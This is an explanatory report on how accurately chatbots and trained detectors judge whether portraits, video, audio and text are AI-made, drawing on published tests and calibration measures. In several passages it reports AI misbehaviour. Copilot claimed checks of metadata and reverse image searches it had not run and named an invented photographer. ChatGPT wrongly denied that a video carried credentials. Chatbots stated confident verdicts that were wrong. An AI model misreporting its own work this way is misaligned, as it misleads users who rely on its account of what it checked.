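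The models had an advantage because they received the portraits at the full 512 by 512 pixels. The web page showed participants the portraits at no more than 450 pixels across, with zooming disabled, and four out of five people took the test on a phone. The participants were volunteers from online communities, so they may not represent their age groups.

Accuracy closely tracked a model's general ability on text, but not on these portraits. Kimi K3, a flagship model released in July with a strong reputation in coding, came twelfth of 19 with 80.9%. Price was also a poor guide to accuracy, since Qwen3-VL, at $0.20 per million input tokens, matched GPT-5.5, at $5.

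### Telling images apart and leaning towards an answer

Models differ widely in the kind of mistake they make, which balanced accuracy does not show. The table therefore adds each judge's sensitivity (d') and criterion (c), where a negative c again means a lean towards answering "AI". Values missing from the study are calculated from the model's counts.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | AI portraits called AI | Real photographs called AI | d' | c |
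|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.1% | 78.8% | 4.5% | 2.42 | +0.42 |
| Adults of all ages | 85.2% | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.33 (twenties) to 0.87 (sixties) | about 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.0% | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 |

Fable 5's perfect score on the 132 AI portraits would make d' infinite, so the researchers used a standard correction that adds half an item to each count. With 15 of the 66 real photographs flagged, the two rates become 132.5 out of 133 and 15.5 out of 67, which give a d' of 3.41 and a c of −0.97. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a judge with the same d' and no bias toward either answer would have a balanced accuracy of about 96%. Fable's bias toward answering "AI" therefore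 lowered its balanced accuracy by about seven percentage points.

Sol scored higher overall because it leaned less strongly toward one answer. The confidence intervals for the two models' d' overlap, so the test does not show which of them separates the portraits better. The difference in their errors is much clearer. Sol flagged one real photograph as AI-made and Fable flagged 15, so a photographer accused of faking a portrait would much prefer Sol. But Sol also missed 17 of the 132 AI portraits, and an editor who wants to stop every fake would prefer Fable.

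Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick both distinguished real portraits from AI-made ones about as well as people in their fifties, whose sensitivity (d') averaged 1.24. But Opus called 86.9% of all the images AI, when two-thirds of them were, and Llama accepted most of the fakes as real. People's sensitivity fell with age, but they did not develop a bias toward answering "real" or "AI".

Of Sol's 17 misses, 13 were portraits by ChatGPT-4o, which is made by the same company as Sol, and four were by Imagen 3. The ChatGPT-4o portraits were also harder for people and for 15 of the 19 models. As with text, a model has no reliable advantage in judging its own company's output.

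These results cover one kind of picture and two generators from July 2025, in a test that gave AI images half the weight. The models may also have been exposed to the material before. The original photographs are public, and the AI versions have been online since August 2025 in a form that reveals which images are real. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the models' scores but write that it would "strengthen our headline conclusion". Inflated scores would strengthen the finding that models have odd biases despite high ability, but would weaken the finding that they have overtaken young adults.

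### Newer generators and pairs of images

Image generators have also improved, and chatbots scored much lower in a test with newer ones. For *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) collected 50 real portraits from the same public collection and 50 portraits from each of seven generators that ranked near the top in December 2025. They showed six models the portraits one at a time, then in pairs of one real and one AI-made portrait, and asked them to pick the fake in each pair. Guessing would score 50% on the pairs. GPT-5.2 did best in both parts.

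| Source of the AI portraits | Six-model average, single images | GPT-5.2, single images | GPT-5.2, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 Pro | 80.6% | 87.9% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.4% | 84.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 66.1% | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 64.9% | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 59.5% | 78.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 54.5% | 72.1% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 50.4% | 65.8% | 80.0% |

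The six models did little better than chance on portraits from Gemini 3, though they had found those from Gemini 2.5 fairly easy. OpenAI's newer generator was also harder to judge than its older one, but ByteDance's newer Seedream was easier. These six models are older than those that beat young adults, so the table does not show how GPT-5.6 Sol would do on the same portraits. It does show that a score on 2025 images may not carry over to images from this year's generators. The paper gives no separate false-positive rates, so readers cannot tell how often each model mistook a real photograph for an AI-made one.

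*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found similar results with images that had circulated on the social network X. Its test was built using the notes that X users write to correct misleading posts. Trained detectors and vision-language models both did worse as image generators improved. The labels came from those notes and from another AI model, so they are imperfect, but they agreed with a manual check for 91% of the sampled AI images. Some note writers also cite Grok or ChatGPT as evidence, so a chatbot's opinion may have influenced a few of the labels.

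In theory, a chatbot should do better when it can compare an image with a genuine photograph. The second picture adds information, and a lean towards "AI" or "real" cannot affect a forced choice between the two. For a judge with no lean, the share of correct answers should rise from Φ(d'/2) on single images to Φ(d'/√2) on pairs, where d' measures how well the judge can tell fake from real and Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. A judge that classifies 79% of single images correctly should therefore pick the fake in about 87% of pairs.

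Adding a known genuine photograph does not reliably improve a chatbot's answer. GPT-5.2 went from 78.8% to 82.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, while Gemini 3 fell from 69.5% to 64.5% and Gemini 2.5 from 62.6% to 45.5%. When the fake came from Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 picked the real photograph as the fake in 79% of pairs. Random guessing would be wrong only half the time, so the model apparently detected a difference but misinterpreted it. Salamon and colleagues suggest that the second image confuses Gemini, but they did not test this explanation.

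### The SynthID experiment

The same study tested whether Gemini's verdicts depend on watermarks. Images from Gemini's website carry a visible sparkle logo in the corner and the hidden SynthID mark. Salamon and colleagues cropped out the logo, disrupted SynthID by running the image through another image generator, or did both. They then asked Gemini to judge 50 images in each version.

| Version of the image | Logo | SynthID | Called AI |
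|---|---|---|---|
| Original | present | present | 100% |
| Cropped | absent | present | 90% |
| Reprocessed | present | disrupted | 100% |
| Cropped and reprocessed | absent | disrupted | 100% |

On images without the logo, Gemini scored 90% when the SynthID watermark was intact, compared with 100% when it was not. The researchers suggest that embedding the watermark smooths away some visible flaws that Gemini would otherwise detect.

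The reprocessing is a simpler explanation. The second generator, Realistic Vision, redrew each picture slightly and may have added flaws of its own, and the paper acknowledges that this step probably made existing flaws more visible. A fair comparison would need Gemini images that had never carried SynthID. The gap is also only five images. The paper reports a p-value of 0.002, but a standard paired test on the verdicts alone gives 0.06. Since every image in this experiment was AI-made, a model that called everything AI would have scored 100% throughout.

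Gemini missed five of the 50 cropped images. It should have flagged all of them if it could detect SynthID by looking at a picture, so the misses suggest that the model itself does not detect the watermark and that the Gemini app needs its separate check to find it.

### Everyday scenes, poor copies and partial edits

People mostly ask about pictures other than clean, studio-style portraits. DFBench covers a much wider range, with 480,000 images that 12 open generators made from captions of everyday scenes, 45,000 real photographs and 15,000 AI-edited photographs. Its models are now old, but its results show which kinds of images are hard to judge.

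Gemini 1.5 Pro was right about 96.8% of the real photographs, largely because it called almost everything real. It flagged only 17.4% of the images from the generator PixArt-Sigma and 0.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Grok 2 flagged more of both, at 46.2% and 12.0%, but it also wrongly flagged more real photographs. Its error rate on these depended on image quality, at under 2% for a clean collection and 37% for one that includes blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. A chatbot could wrongly flag an old phone picture, or one that people have forwarded many times, for the same reason.

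AI-edited photographs were harder still for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which flagged between 1.3% and 6.4% of them, depending on the type of edit. Grok 2 flagged 41% to 62% of the edited photographs and 11% of the unedited originals. Most of the pixels in an edited photograph are genuine, so "Is this AI?" has no clear answer, as with an essay that a model has polished.

Newer models have also struggled with such pictures. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) contains 79 fakes and 21 real photographs, all chosen to be difficult. The fakes include face swaps on genuine selfies, stills from AI video, and photographs retouched with a phone's built-in AI tools. Of the 100 images, 78 measure 256 pixels or less on the longer side. The table compares some of the chatbots with commercial trained detectors.

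| Judge | Type | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | chatbot | 51.9% | 1 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | chatbot | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
| GPT | chatbot | 22.8% | 2 of 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chatbot | 16.5% | 0 of 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | chatbot | 89.9% | 21 of 21 |
| Neural Defend | trained detector | 98.7% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | trained detector | 83.5% | 2 of 21 |
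| Hive | trained detector | 30.4% | 0 of 21 |

GLM-5.2 caught most of the fakes only because it called nearly everything fake. On poor copies, the two best of the trained detectors did far better than the chatbots, so the chatbots' knowledge of anatomy and lighting gave them no advantage there. But Hive and two other commercial services caught about as few fakes as Claude did, so paying for a detector did not guarantee better results. The leaderboard lists Gemini and GPT without version numbers, and 21 real photographs are too few to compare low false-positive rates.

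Claude Opus 4.8 flagged as fake none of the 21 real photographs in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, but 68.2% of the real portraits in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Zero errors in 21 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so chance cannot explain the difference. The set-ups differed, however. Deshmukh and colleagues gave no labelled examples and asked for a probability that the image was fake, and their pictures were smaller and of different kinds. Because the two studies give opposite impressions of whether Opus is too suspicious or too trusting, a user cannot take a model's bias from a published test and correct for it in their own use.

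### Receipts and identity cards

Identity documents ought to suit a chatbot that looks for visible mistakes. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, points out that their fixed fonts, regulated field positions and standard backgrounds leave a forger little room for error. AI-altered cards in the collections it reviews show mismatched fonts, overlapping characters and breaks in the background pattern. But the flaws vary from card to card, and a forger can discard the bad attempts.

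Trained detectors can also fail on documents when the files are compressed. *TextRich* (2026) tested one called NPR on text-heavy images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, along with real material such as screenshots and posters. NPR did extremely well on the original files, but after JPEG compression it missed nearly all the AI images in all six categories. Messaging apps usually compress photos too, such as a picture of a receipt. Part of NPR's original success may have come from traces of compression, because the AI images were stored in the lossless PNG format and some of the real ones as JPEGs.

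There is little direct evidence on how well chatbots judge documents, and it is not encouraging. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that GPT-Image-2 cannot recognise its own faked documents.

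## How well chatbots judge video and news pictures

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a video or news picture is real may want to know whether AI made it or whether it shows the event in the caption. For example, a genuine clip of an old fire posted as last night's missile strike isn't AI-made, but its caption is false. According to *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata* (Peterka and Bohacek, 2025), misattributed and out-of-context pictures are the leading form of media manipulation.

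A chatbot can look at the file, search the web, or check for a watermark or signed metadata. Consumer products combine these methods, any of which can fail. Testers have recorded high failure rates, mostly on models that the companies have since replaced.

### What a chatbot receives from a video

In most research tests, the model receives a video as a short series of still frames. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used eight frames from each clip. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 16, shrunk to 256 pixels on the shorter side. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames, and 16 evenly spaced ones are about two-thirds of a second apart. If a hand gains a sixth finger for a quarter of a second, the model may never receive a frame that shows it.

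Missing frames are probably not the main problem, though. Liang and colleagues gave five trained detectors the same number of frames but took half of the frames from around the moment of greatest change. The detectors' average score rose by only about one percentage point. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with chatbots.

Some models also accept sound. Wang and colleagues tested this on ASMR videos, in which people tap, cut or brush objects close to a microphone to give listeners a relaxing tingle. Adding the soundtrack raised accuracy by about five points on average for clips from OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. Sora 2 often produced a human voice instead of the sound of the object.

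Even so, Gemini 3 Pro averaged only 70.6% and GPT-5 55.8% across four other sets of real and AI-made clips, including one from Veo 3.1. Ten human annotators averaged 87.5%. Models often missed flaws in the Sora clips that people easily noticed, such as a tomato that kept its shape after a knife sliced it.

### Sora videos in January 2026

The best-known test of consumer chatbots on video comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. Its analysts used Sora to make 20 videos of false claims that had already spread online (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). They used a free online tool to remove the moving logo that Sora adds to its videos, then uploaded each video with and without the logo to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each one, so each chatbot gave 40 answers on the videos without a logo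 and 40 on those with one.

| Chatbot | Failures without the watermark | Failures with the watermark | Tests in which it admitted it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% | 10% |

Refusals to answer count as failures because they do not tell the user that the video is fake. This is reasonable for measuring how well chatbots warn people, but it treats "I can't tell" as an error even though that may be the most honest answer. All the videos were fake, so the test does not measure how often chatbots call real videos fake.

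The chatbots also mistook events in the videos without a logo for real news. One video showed an American immigration officer arresting a six-year-old child. ChatGPT and Gemini both replied that news sources confirmed the event or were consistent with it, and both placed it at the US-Mexico border. Web search does not help if the chatbot treats real stories on a similar subject as confirmation.

When the logo was present, the chatbots usually cited it as evidence and seemed to search more thoroughly for fact checks of the claim. In a test by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro also depended on the logo, flagging 79.2% of Sora 2 clips that had it and 24.7% of those that didn't. A visible mark can also mislead a model that does not recognise it. Grok described one of NewsGuard's marked videos, about Pakistan sending fighter jets to Iran, as a segment from "Sora News", which does not exist.

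OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but did not explain why ChatGPT so rarely tells users this. Google replied that it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI. Gemini did well on that narrower task, correctly identifying all five images that NewsGuard had made with Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and stripped of visible marks. Two months earlier, AFP (2025) had found that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot called a fabricated protest picture genuine, although it was made with Google's own AI. Marking AI output therefore helps users only when the product runs the check and the mark is still readable.

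Signed metadata is easier to lose. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter downloaded a Sora video with the site's download button, and the file kept its Content Credentials. Right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about a video with credentials, it confidently said there were none. If ChatGPT ignores video metadata as it ignores image metadata, it should have said that it could not check.

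NewsGuard did not record which model versions it used. The Decoder presumed they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The companies behind all three have released newer models since, so the failure rates describe the apps as they were in January 2026, not the ones people use today.

### Later models on crisis footage

Liang and colleagues ran the most demanding test of later models in June and July 2026. They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave the first frame of each clip, with a written description, to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. A fake rocket launch, for example, begins with a real picture of the rocket on its pad. The researchers removed the sound and saved all the clips in the same video format so that models could not use either to tell real from fake.

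The table shows how two of the models did when asked for a simple verdict of "real" or "fake", alongside 20 human reviewers. The last two columns are calculated from the rates in the first two.

| Judge | AI clips called AI | Real clips called AI | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.70 | +2.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 27.6% | 0.71 | +0.24 |
| Human reviewers | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 | +0.24 |

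Gemini caught half of the fakes and GPT-5.5 caught almost none, because it called almost everything real, but their sensitivity (d') is nearly the same. When asked for a rating from 0 to 100 as well as a verdict, GPT-5.5 rated the fake higher than its real counterpart about 62% of the time, close to Gemini's 64%. GPT-5.5's ratings therefore contained some information about which clips were fake, but a user who saw only its verdicts would have learned almost nothing. Gemini's verdicts were more useful for finding fakes, but they also labelled more than a quarter of the genuine crisis footage AI-made.

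The human reviewers did only moderately better. They could also answer "uncertain", and the table counts those answers, about 6% of the total, as not flagging the clip. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was the hardest generator for both people and Gemini. People flagged 40.7% of its clips, and Gemini's balanced accuracy on them was 54.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. For 633 of the fakes, all five reviewers judged the clip to be real, and Gemini flagged only about a third of those. An editor who is fooled by a convincing clip and checks it with Gemini will therefore often get the same wrong answer.

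GPT-5.5 scored much better on a different test. *Verus-Insight* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared models on four collections of real and AI-made videos.

| Model | Artifact-Bench | ViF-Bench | Verus-Bench | RewardData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53.6% | 62.7% | 89.1% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66.8% | 72.2% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.6% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 51.6% |

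The figures are balanced accuracies. GPT-5.5 scores about 40 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on two collections and 16 points lower on another, so it would be equally misleading to say that GPT-5.5 detects 94% of AI videos or that it detects 4%.

The choice of videos probably explains much of the difference. For Verus-Bench, Zhang and colleagues took AI videos from the internet and real ones from the internet and existing research collections, without matching each fake to a real clip. A model could partly separate the two groups by subject, picture quality or any logos left in the AI videos. Those clues disappear when the real and fake clips start from the same frame. But people also judge unmatched videos in everyday life, so results on the easier collections are still relevant. Several members of the team work for Kling, which makes a video generator, and the paper mainly presents the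 team's own detector. That detector scored 89.1% on Verus-Bench, the same as GPT-5.5.

Trained detectors are not a dependable alternative for this material. Seven of them scored from 67.6% to 98.6% in earlier public tests, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On the crisis footage, they averaged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the video generator.

One detector, Skyra, had apparently learned to use a clip's length as a clue. In its standard set-up, each frame comes with a time label, and many AI videos in the data released with it end at exactly five seconds. When Liang and colleagues regenerated one set of fakes to last about five seconds, a version of Skyra caught 96.4% of them, up from 33.8%. When they replaced the time labels with frame numbers but left the pictures unchanged, its balanced accuracy across all nine generators fell from 68.5% to 54.4%.

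Sharing a video can weaken the evidence further. Liang and colleagues simulated social media sharing by recompressing and shrinking clips, lowering their frame rate and adding an invented news badge. The average share of fakes caught by Skyra and a second detector, BusterX++, fell from 46.0% to 1.4% across five set-ups. Adding only the badge to recompressed clips cut the share from 29.9% to 14.0%. The researchers did not test ChatGPT or Gemini this way, but Grok's "Sora News" reply suggests that chatbots can also mistake a logo for a sign of authenticity.

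No published test shows how well today's leading models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, judge video, and nobody has published a repeat of NewsGuard's test on the current consumer apps. GPT-5.5 did poorly on crisis footage, but later models may do better, since its successor did clearly better on portraits. That improvement is a reason to test later models, but it doesn't show that they have become better at judging video.

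### Searching for the source of a photograph

Finding where a news photograph was first published is often a better check than examining its pixels. The Tow Center tested seven chatbots on this in August 2025: two versions of ChatGPT, plus Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the researchers gave each chatbot ten real photographs by agency photojournalists and asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the correct place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct.

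Requiring the photographer's name is strict, because someone who only wants to know whether a flood happened in Spain does not need it. But a person could have found all three facts fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which compares the picture's colours, shapes and textures with those of stored images. Most of the chatbots instead appeared to describe the picture in words and search for that description, which many photographs could fit. One version of ChatGPT said a picture of a kitchen damaged by the 2023 Morocco earthquake was from wartime Ukraine, because there were pictures from both places of a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

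Perplexity correctly identified a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia from a car's number plate, the buildings and the muddy water. It was the only one of the ten photographs that this version of Perplexity got fully right. Grok identified many of the same details but gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. A chatbot that starts from the wrong city will usually also find the wrong date and photographer.

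The chatbots judged places better than dates. Peterka and Bohacek found the same pattern when they tested how well six language models could judge whether a picture's place and date of origin matched a news article. Buildings and street signs can identify a city, but they rarely show whether a protest happened this year or last. Chatbots' skill with places is useful to specialists. An investigation by the research group Bellingcat found that several ChatGPT models located photographs better than Google Lens, Google's image search tool.

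Every chatbot in the Tow Center's test called at least one of the ten real photographs AI-made, and one version of ChatGPT did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets. Even a good search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a picture is AI-made, because a new picture from a witness has no earlier copies to find. The evidence is weaker still when the chatbot has searched only for a description of the picture. Sometimes a chatbot called a downloaded photograph AI-made but accepted a screenshot of the same picture, or the reverse.

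Users also cannot assume that a chatbot has run the checks it lists. Copilot claimed to have read the metadata of a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar and to have searched for the image with three reverse image tools. The file was a screenshot without that metadata, and Copilot concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Longer "deep research" modes gave more answers but not necessarily more correct ones.

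### Breaking news and false captions

Search is least helpful when a false story is new, because few people have published a correction. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began questioning chatbots just before it published each of its articles and again afterwards. Reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and sent it to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The charity recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, some shared by several models. It did not publish the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

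Full Fact lists 33 of the errors as coming before publication. In 14 of these, a chatbot accepted a fabricated or edited picture or video as genuine. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real. In another 12, a chatbot assigned footage to the wrong event or mistook it for news. ChatGPT described a video game clip as Israel's missile defences, and Grok identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Only one error was a false accusation of AI use, when Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. The other six did not concern pictures or video. A perfect AI detector would have prevented fewer than half of the 33 errors.

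Some answers improved once the fact checks were online. Every chatbot that had accepted the Ryanair picture changed its answer, and Grok corrected its answer about an AI image of burning Jewish charity ambulances. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said that an AI image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-made. Search can also supply false support. One Gemini model wrongly said that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles.

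OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had used an API, which lets developers connect their own software to a model. OpenAI said that this did not test the normal ChatGPT experience, and that sending links to social media posts instead of the image or video files affected the results. The second objection is serious because a model that cannot open a link may never receive the picture. That seems to explain some of the answers. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro described an AI image of a rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. But ordinary users paste links too, and a chatbot should indicate when it cannot access a picture.

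Google called the Gemini models out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The complaint about age is fair for the two Gemini 2.5 models but less convincing for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to the generation that Full Fact described as Google's most recent. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, when Gemini could find the charity's corrections online. The retest shows that Gemini could repeat a published correction, but not how it would have answered before the corrections were published. X did not comment on Grok's errors.

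Chatbots seem to do better when the question states the false claim in writing. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", although some search engines' AI summaries warranted more caution. A chatbot can search for a written claim directly, but it must first work out what an unfamiliar picture shows.

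### Cloned voices

There is less evidence on sound alone. In *SEAR*, Wan, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested six audio models in September 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-Audio-1.5. The recordings came from two standard collections of real and fake speech, from 2019 and 2021. The 2021 collection includes speech altered by internet and telephone transmission.

Gemini did best at telling real speech from fake, but it scored only 45% to 52%. The score combines performance on real and fake speech, and a perfect judge would get 100%. GPT-Audio-1.5 scored between 13% and 15%. Scores that low arise when a model gives almost every recording the same answer and that answer is wrong for most of them.

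The researchers also asked the models which of four acoustic features most strongly suggested a fake. No model did better than 25%, the rate for random guessing. When Wan and colleagues gave another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, measurements of the sound from ordinary audio software, its error rate fell from 36.3% to 24.5% on the 2019 collection, but only from 36.4% to 33.5% on the 2021 one.

These results are limited evidence of how well chatbots recognise a voice cloned with a current generator, and the researchers tested the two commercial models through developer access. NewsGuard's *Risky AI*, by Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), tests whether voice assistants will speak false claims aloud, not whether they can recognise a fake voice. No published test measures how well the ChatGPT or Gemini apps recognise cloned voices, so someone who receives a suspicious voicemail has no error rate for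 judging a chatbot's answer.

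## What the stated confidence and the given reasons are worth

A user who doesn't know a chatbot's error rate still has its answer, which often includes a percentage and some reasons, such as "I'm 95% confident that this is AI-generated because the skin is too smooth." In mid-2025, such percentages were almost useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. By July 2026 they had become more informative, at least for the best models judging portraits. The reasons often describe real features of a text or picture, but chatbots give much the same reasons for right and wrong verdicts.

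### Where a written "95%" comes from

A chatbot generates "95%" as text, like the rest of its reply, without looking up how often its earlier verdicts were right. The number may reflect something the model learned about how hard such questions are, or just the figures people tend to write when they sound sure. In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025) collected 525 verdicts that three chatbots gave on text, each with a confidence on a scale from 0 to 100%. No figure was below 70%, and most were 85, 90 or 95%.

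Before the model writes a verdict, it also assigns a probability to every token that could come next, perhaps 0.70 to "AI" and 0.30 to "REAL". After writing "AI", it can still give its confidence as "95", because it predicts that number separately. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which written confidence was often a poor guide to accuracy even when the token probabilities were informative. Some developer interfaces return these probabilities, but chat apps normally don't show them.

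A user can get another number by asking the same question in many new conversations and counting the answers. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities and does no reasoning first, a 0.70 probability of "AI" should produce that answer in about 70 of 100 runs. At the most repeatable setting, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same probability would produce "AI" nearly every time. If the model reasons first and concludes "AI", the probability of that token may be close to 1, even though another run might have concluded "REAL".

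The percentage a chatbot writes, its token probability and the agreement between its runs can differ from one another, and none of them is the chance that its verdict is right. Only a test on items of known origin can show how closely any of them matches that chance.

Users also need to know what the percentage measures. "80% AI" could mean an 80% chance that AI wrote the essay, or that AI wrote four-fifths of it. In the main experiment by Desai and colleagues, the models estimated the share of the prose and ideas that AI had supplied. An answer of 0.5 can therefore mean a confident estimate that a person and an AI contributed equally, rather than uncertainty about who wrote the essay.

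### How researchers score a percentage

A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Researchers measure this in several ways. In the formulas below, p is the stated confidence written as a fraction, o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of answers.

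Gap = mean of p − share of answers that are right

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in group b − mean p in group b|

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Resolution = mean p when right − mean p when wrong

The gap shows whether a model is overconfident on average. For the calibration error, researchers first sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, so n_b is the number of answers in group b. This catches errors that the gap misses, because too much confidence in one group can cancel out too little in another. The Brier score penalises each answer by the square of its distance from the truth, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Zero is perfect, and a judge that always writes 50% scores 0.25. Resolution, in the sense that Kim and colleagues use, measures whether the model writes higher numbers when it is right. (Forecasters use the same word for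 a slightly different quantity.)

Suppose three invented judges each answer the same ten questions and get six right.

| Stated confidence | Gap | Calibration error | Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers (four right), 60% on five (two right) | +15 points | 0.15 | 0.225 | 12.5 points |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| 95% every time | +35 points | 0.35 | 0.363 | 0 |

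The judge in the top row has a mean confidence of 80% on its six right answers and 67.5% on its four wrong ones, so its resolution is 12.5 points. Its calibration error is 0.15 (half of 0.1 plus half of 0.2). This judge is overconfident, but a user can still use its stated confidence to decide which answers to trust more. A user can't do that with the judge that always writes 60%, which is perfectly calibrated but gives the same number for every item. Good average calibration is therefore not enough for someone who wants to know about one particular essay.

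### Three chatbots in mid-2025

Burger and colleagues tested the web versions of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and early June 2025. The texts were 25 passages about computing that people wrote before 2020 and 150 AI-written ones. For half of the AI texts, the researchers told the model to write casually and avoid sounding like an AI. Each chatbot judged every text once, each time in a new conversation, and gave a verdict, a confidence level and brief reasons.

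Burger and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's mean confidence was 89.9% when it was right and 89.1% when it was wrong. Gemini's was 87.8% when right and 87.9% when wrong. Claude's separated right from wrong answers slightly better, at 87.5% and 83.5% respectively. The researchers conclude that the confidence scores are "effectively useless".

Those averages cover all the texts. The individual verdicts on the 25 human passages are more troubling, because each error is a false accusation. This table gives the means calculated from those verdicts.

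| Chatbot | Human passages called AI | Mean confidence in those wrong verdicts | Mean confidence when it correctly answered "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 of 25 | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 25 | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 of 25 | 82.6% | 78.9% |

Gemini and Claude gave higher confidence percentages when they wrongly labelled human writing as AI-made than when they correctly labelled it as human. Each made only seven or eight errors, so the difference could be due to chance. But acting only on high percentages would not have protected a teacher from false accusations, since GPT-4 Turbo gave at least 85% in all 22 cases where it made this mistake.

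The study ran each text only once, so it cannot show how much the numbers vary between runs. It is good evidence about the chatbots teachers were using in 2025 but weak evidence about today's, because the companies have since replaced all three models.

### Portraits in June and July 2026

Kim and colleagues asked 19 newer models to state their confidence in each verdict on a portrait. Most of the 14 models from June were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick had the widest gap, 29 points, between its mean confidence (87.5%) and its balanced accuracy (58.3%). Mistral Medium 3.1 was overconfident by 28 points and GLM-4.6V by 22. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were underconfident by between 3 and 7 points.

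The June models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to which of their verdicts were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best resolution, at 7.8 points. Most models were within two points of zero, and at least one was more confident when wrong than when right.

The five July models were better on both measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 0.1 points, and the other four models' gaps were within six points of zero. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three, had the highest resolution at 12.4 points. The two leaders' Brier scores improved on the June best of 0.098. Llama's score of 0.437 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 50% every time.

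The figures for the two leaders show how much this helps a user. The study gives the Brier scores, and the other rows are calculated from its results.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 180 of 198 | 183 of 198 |
| Mean confidence when right | 93.7% | 83.6% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 85.2% | 74.3% |
| Brier score | 0.073 | 0.070 |
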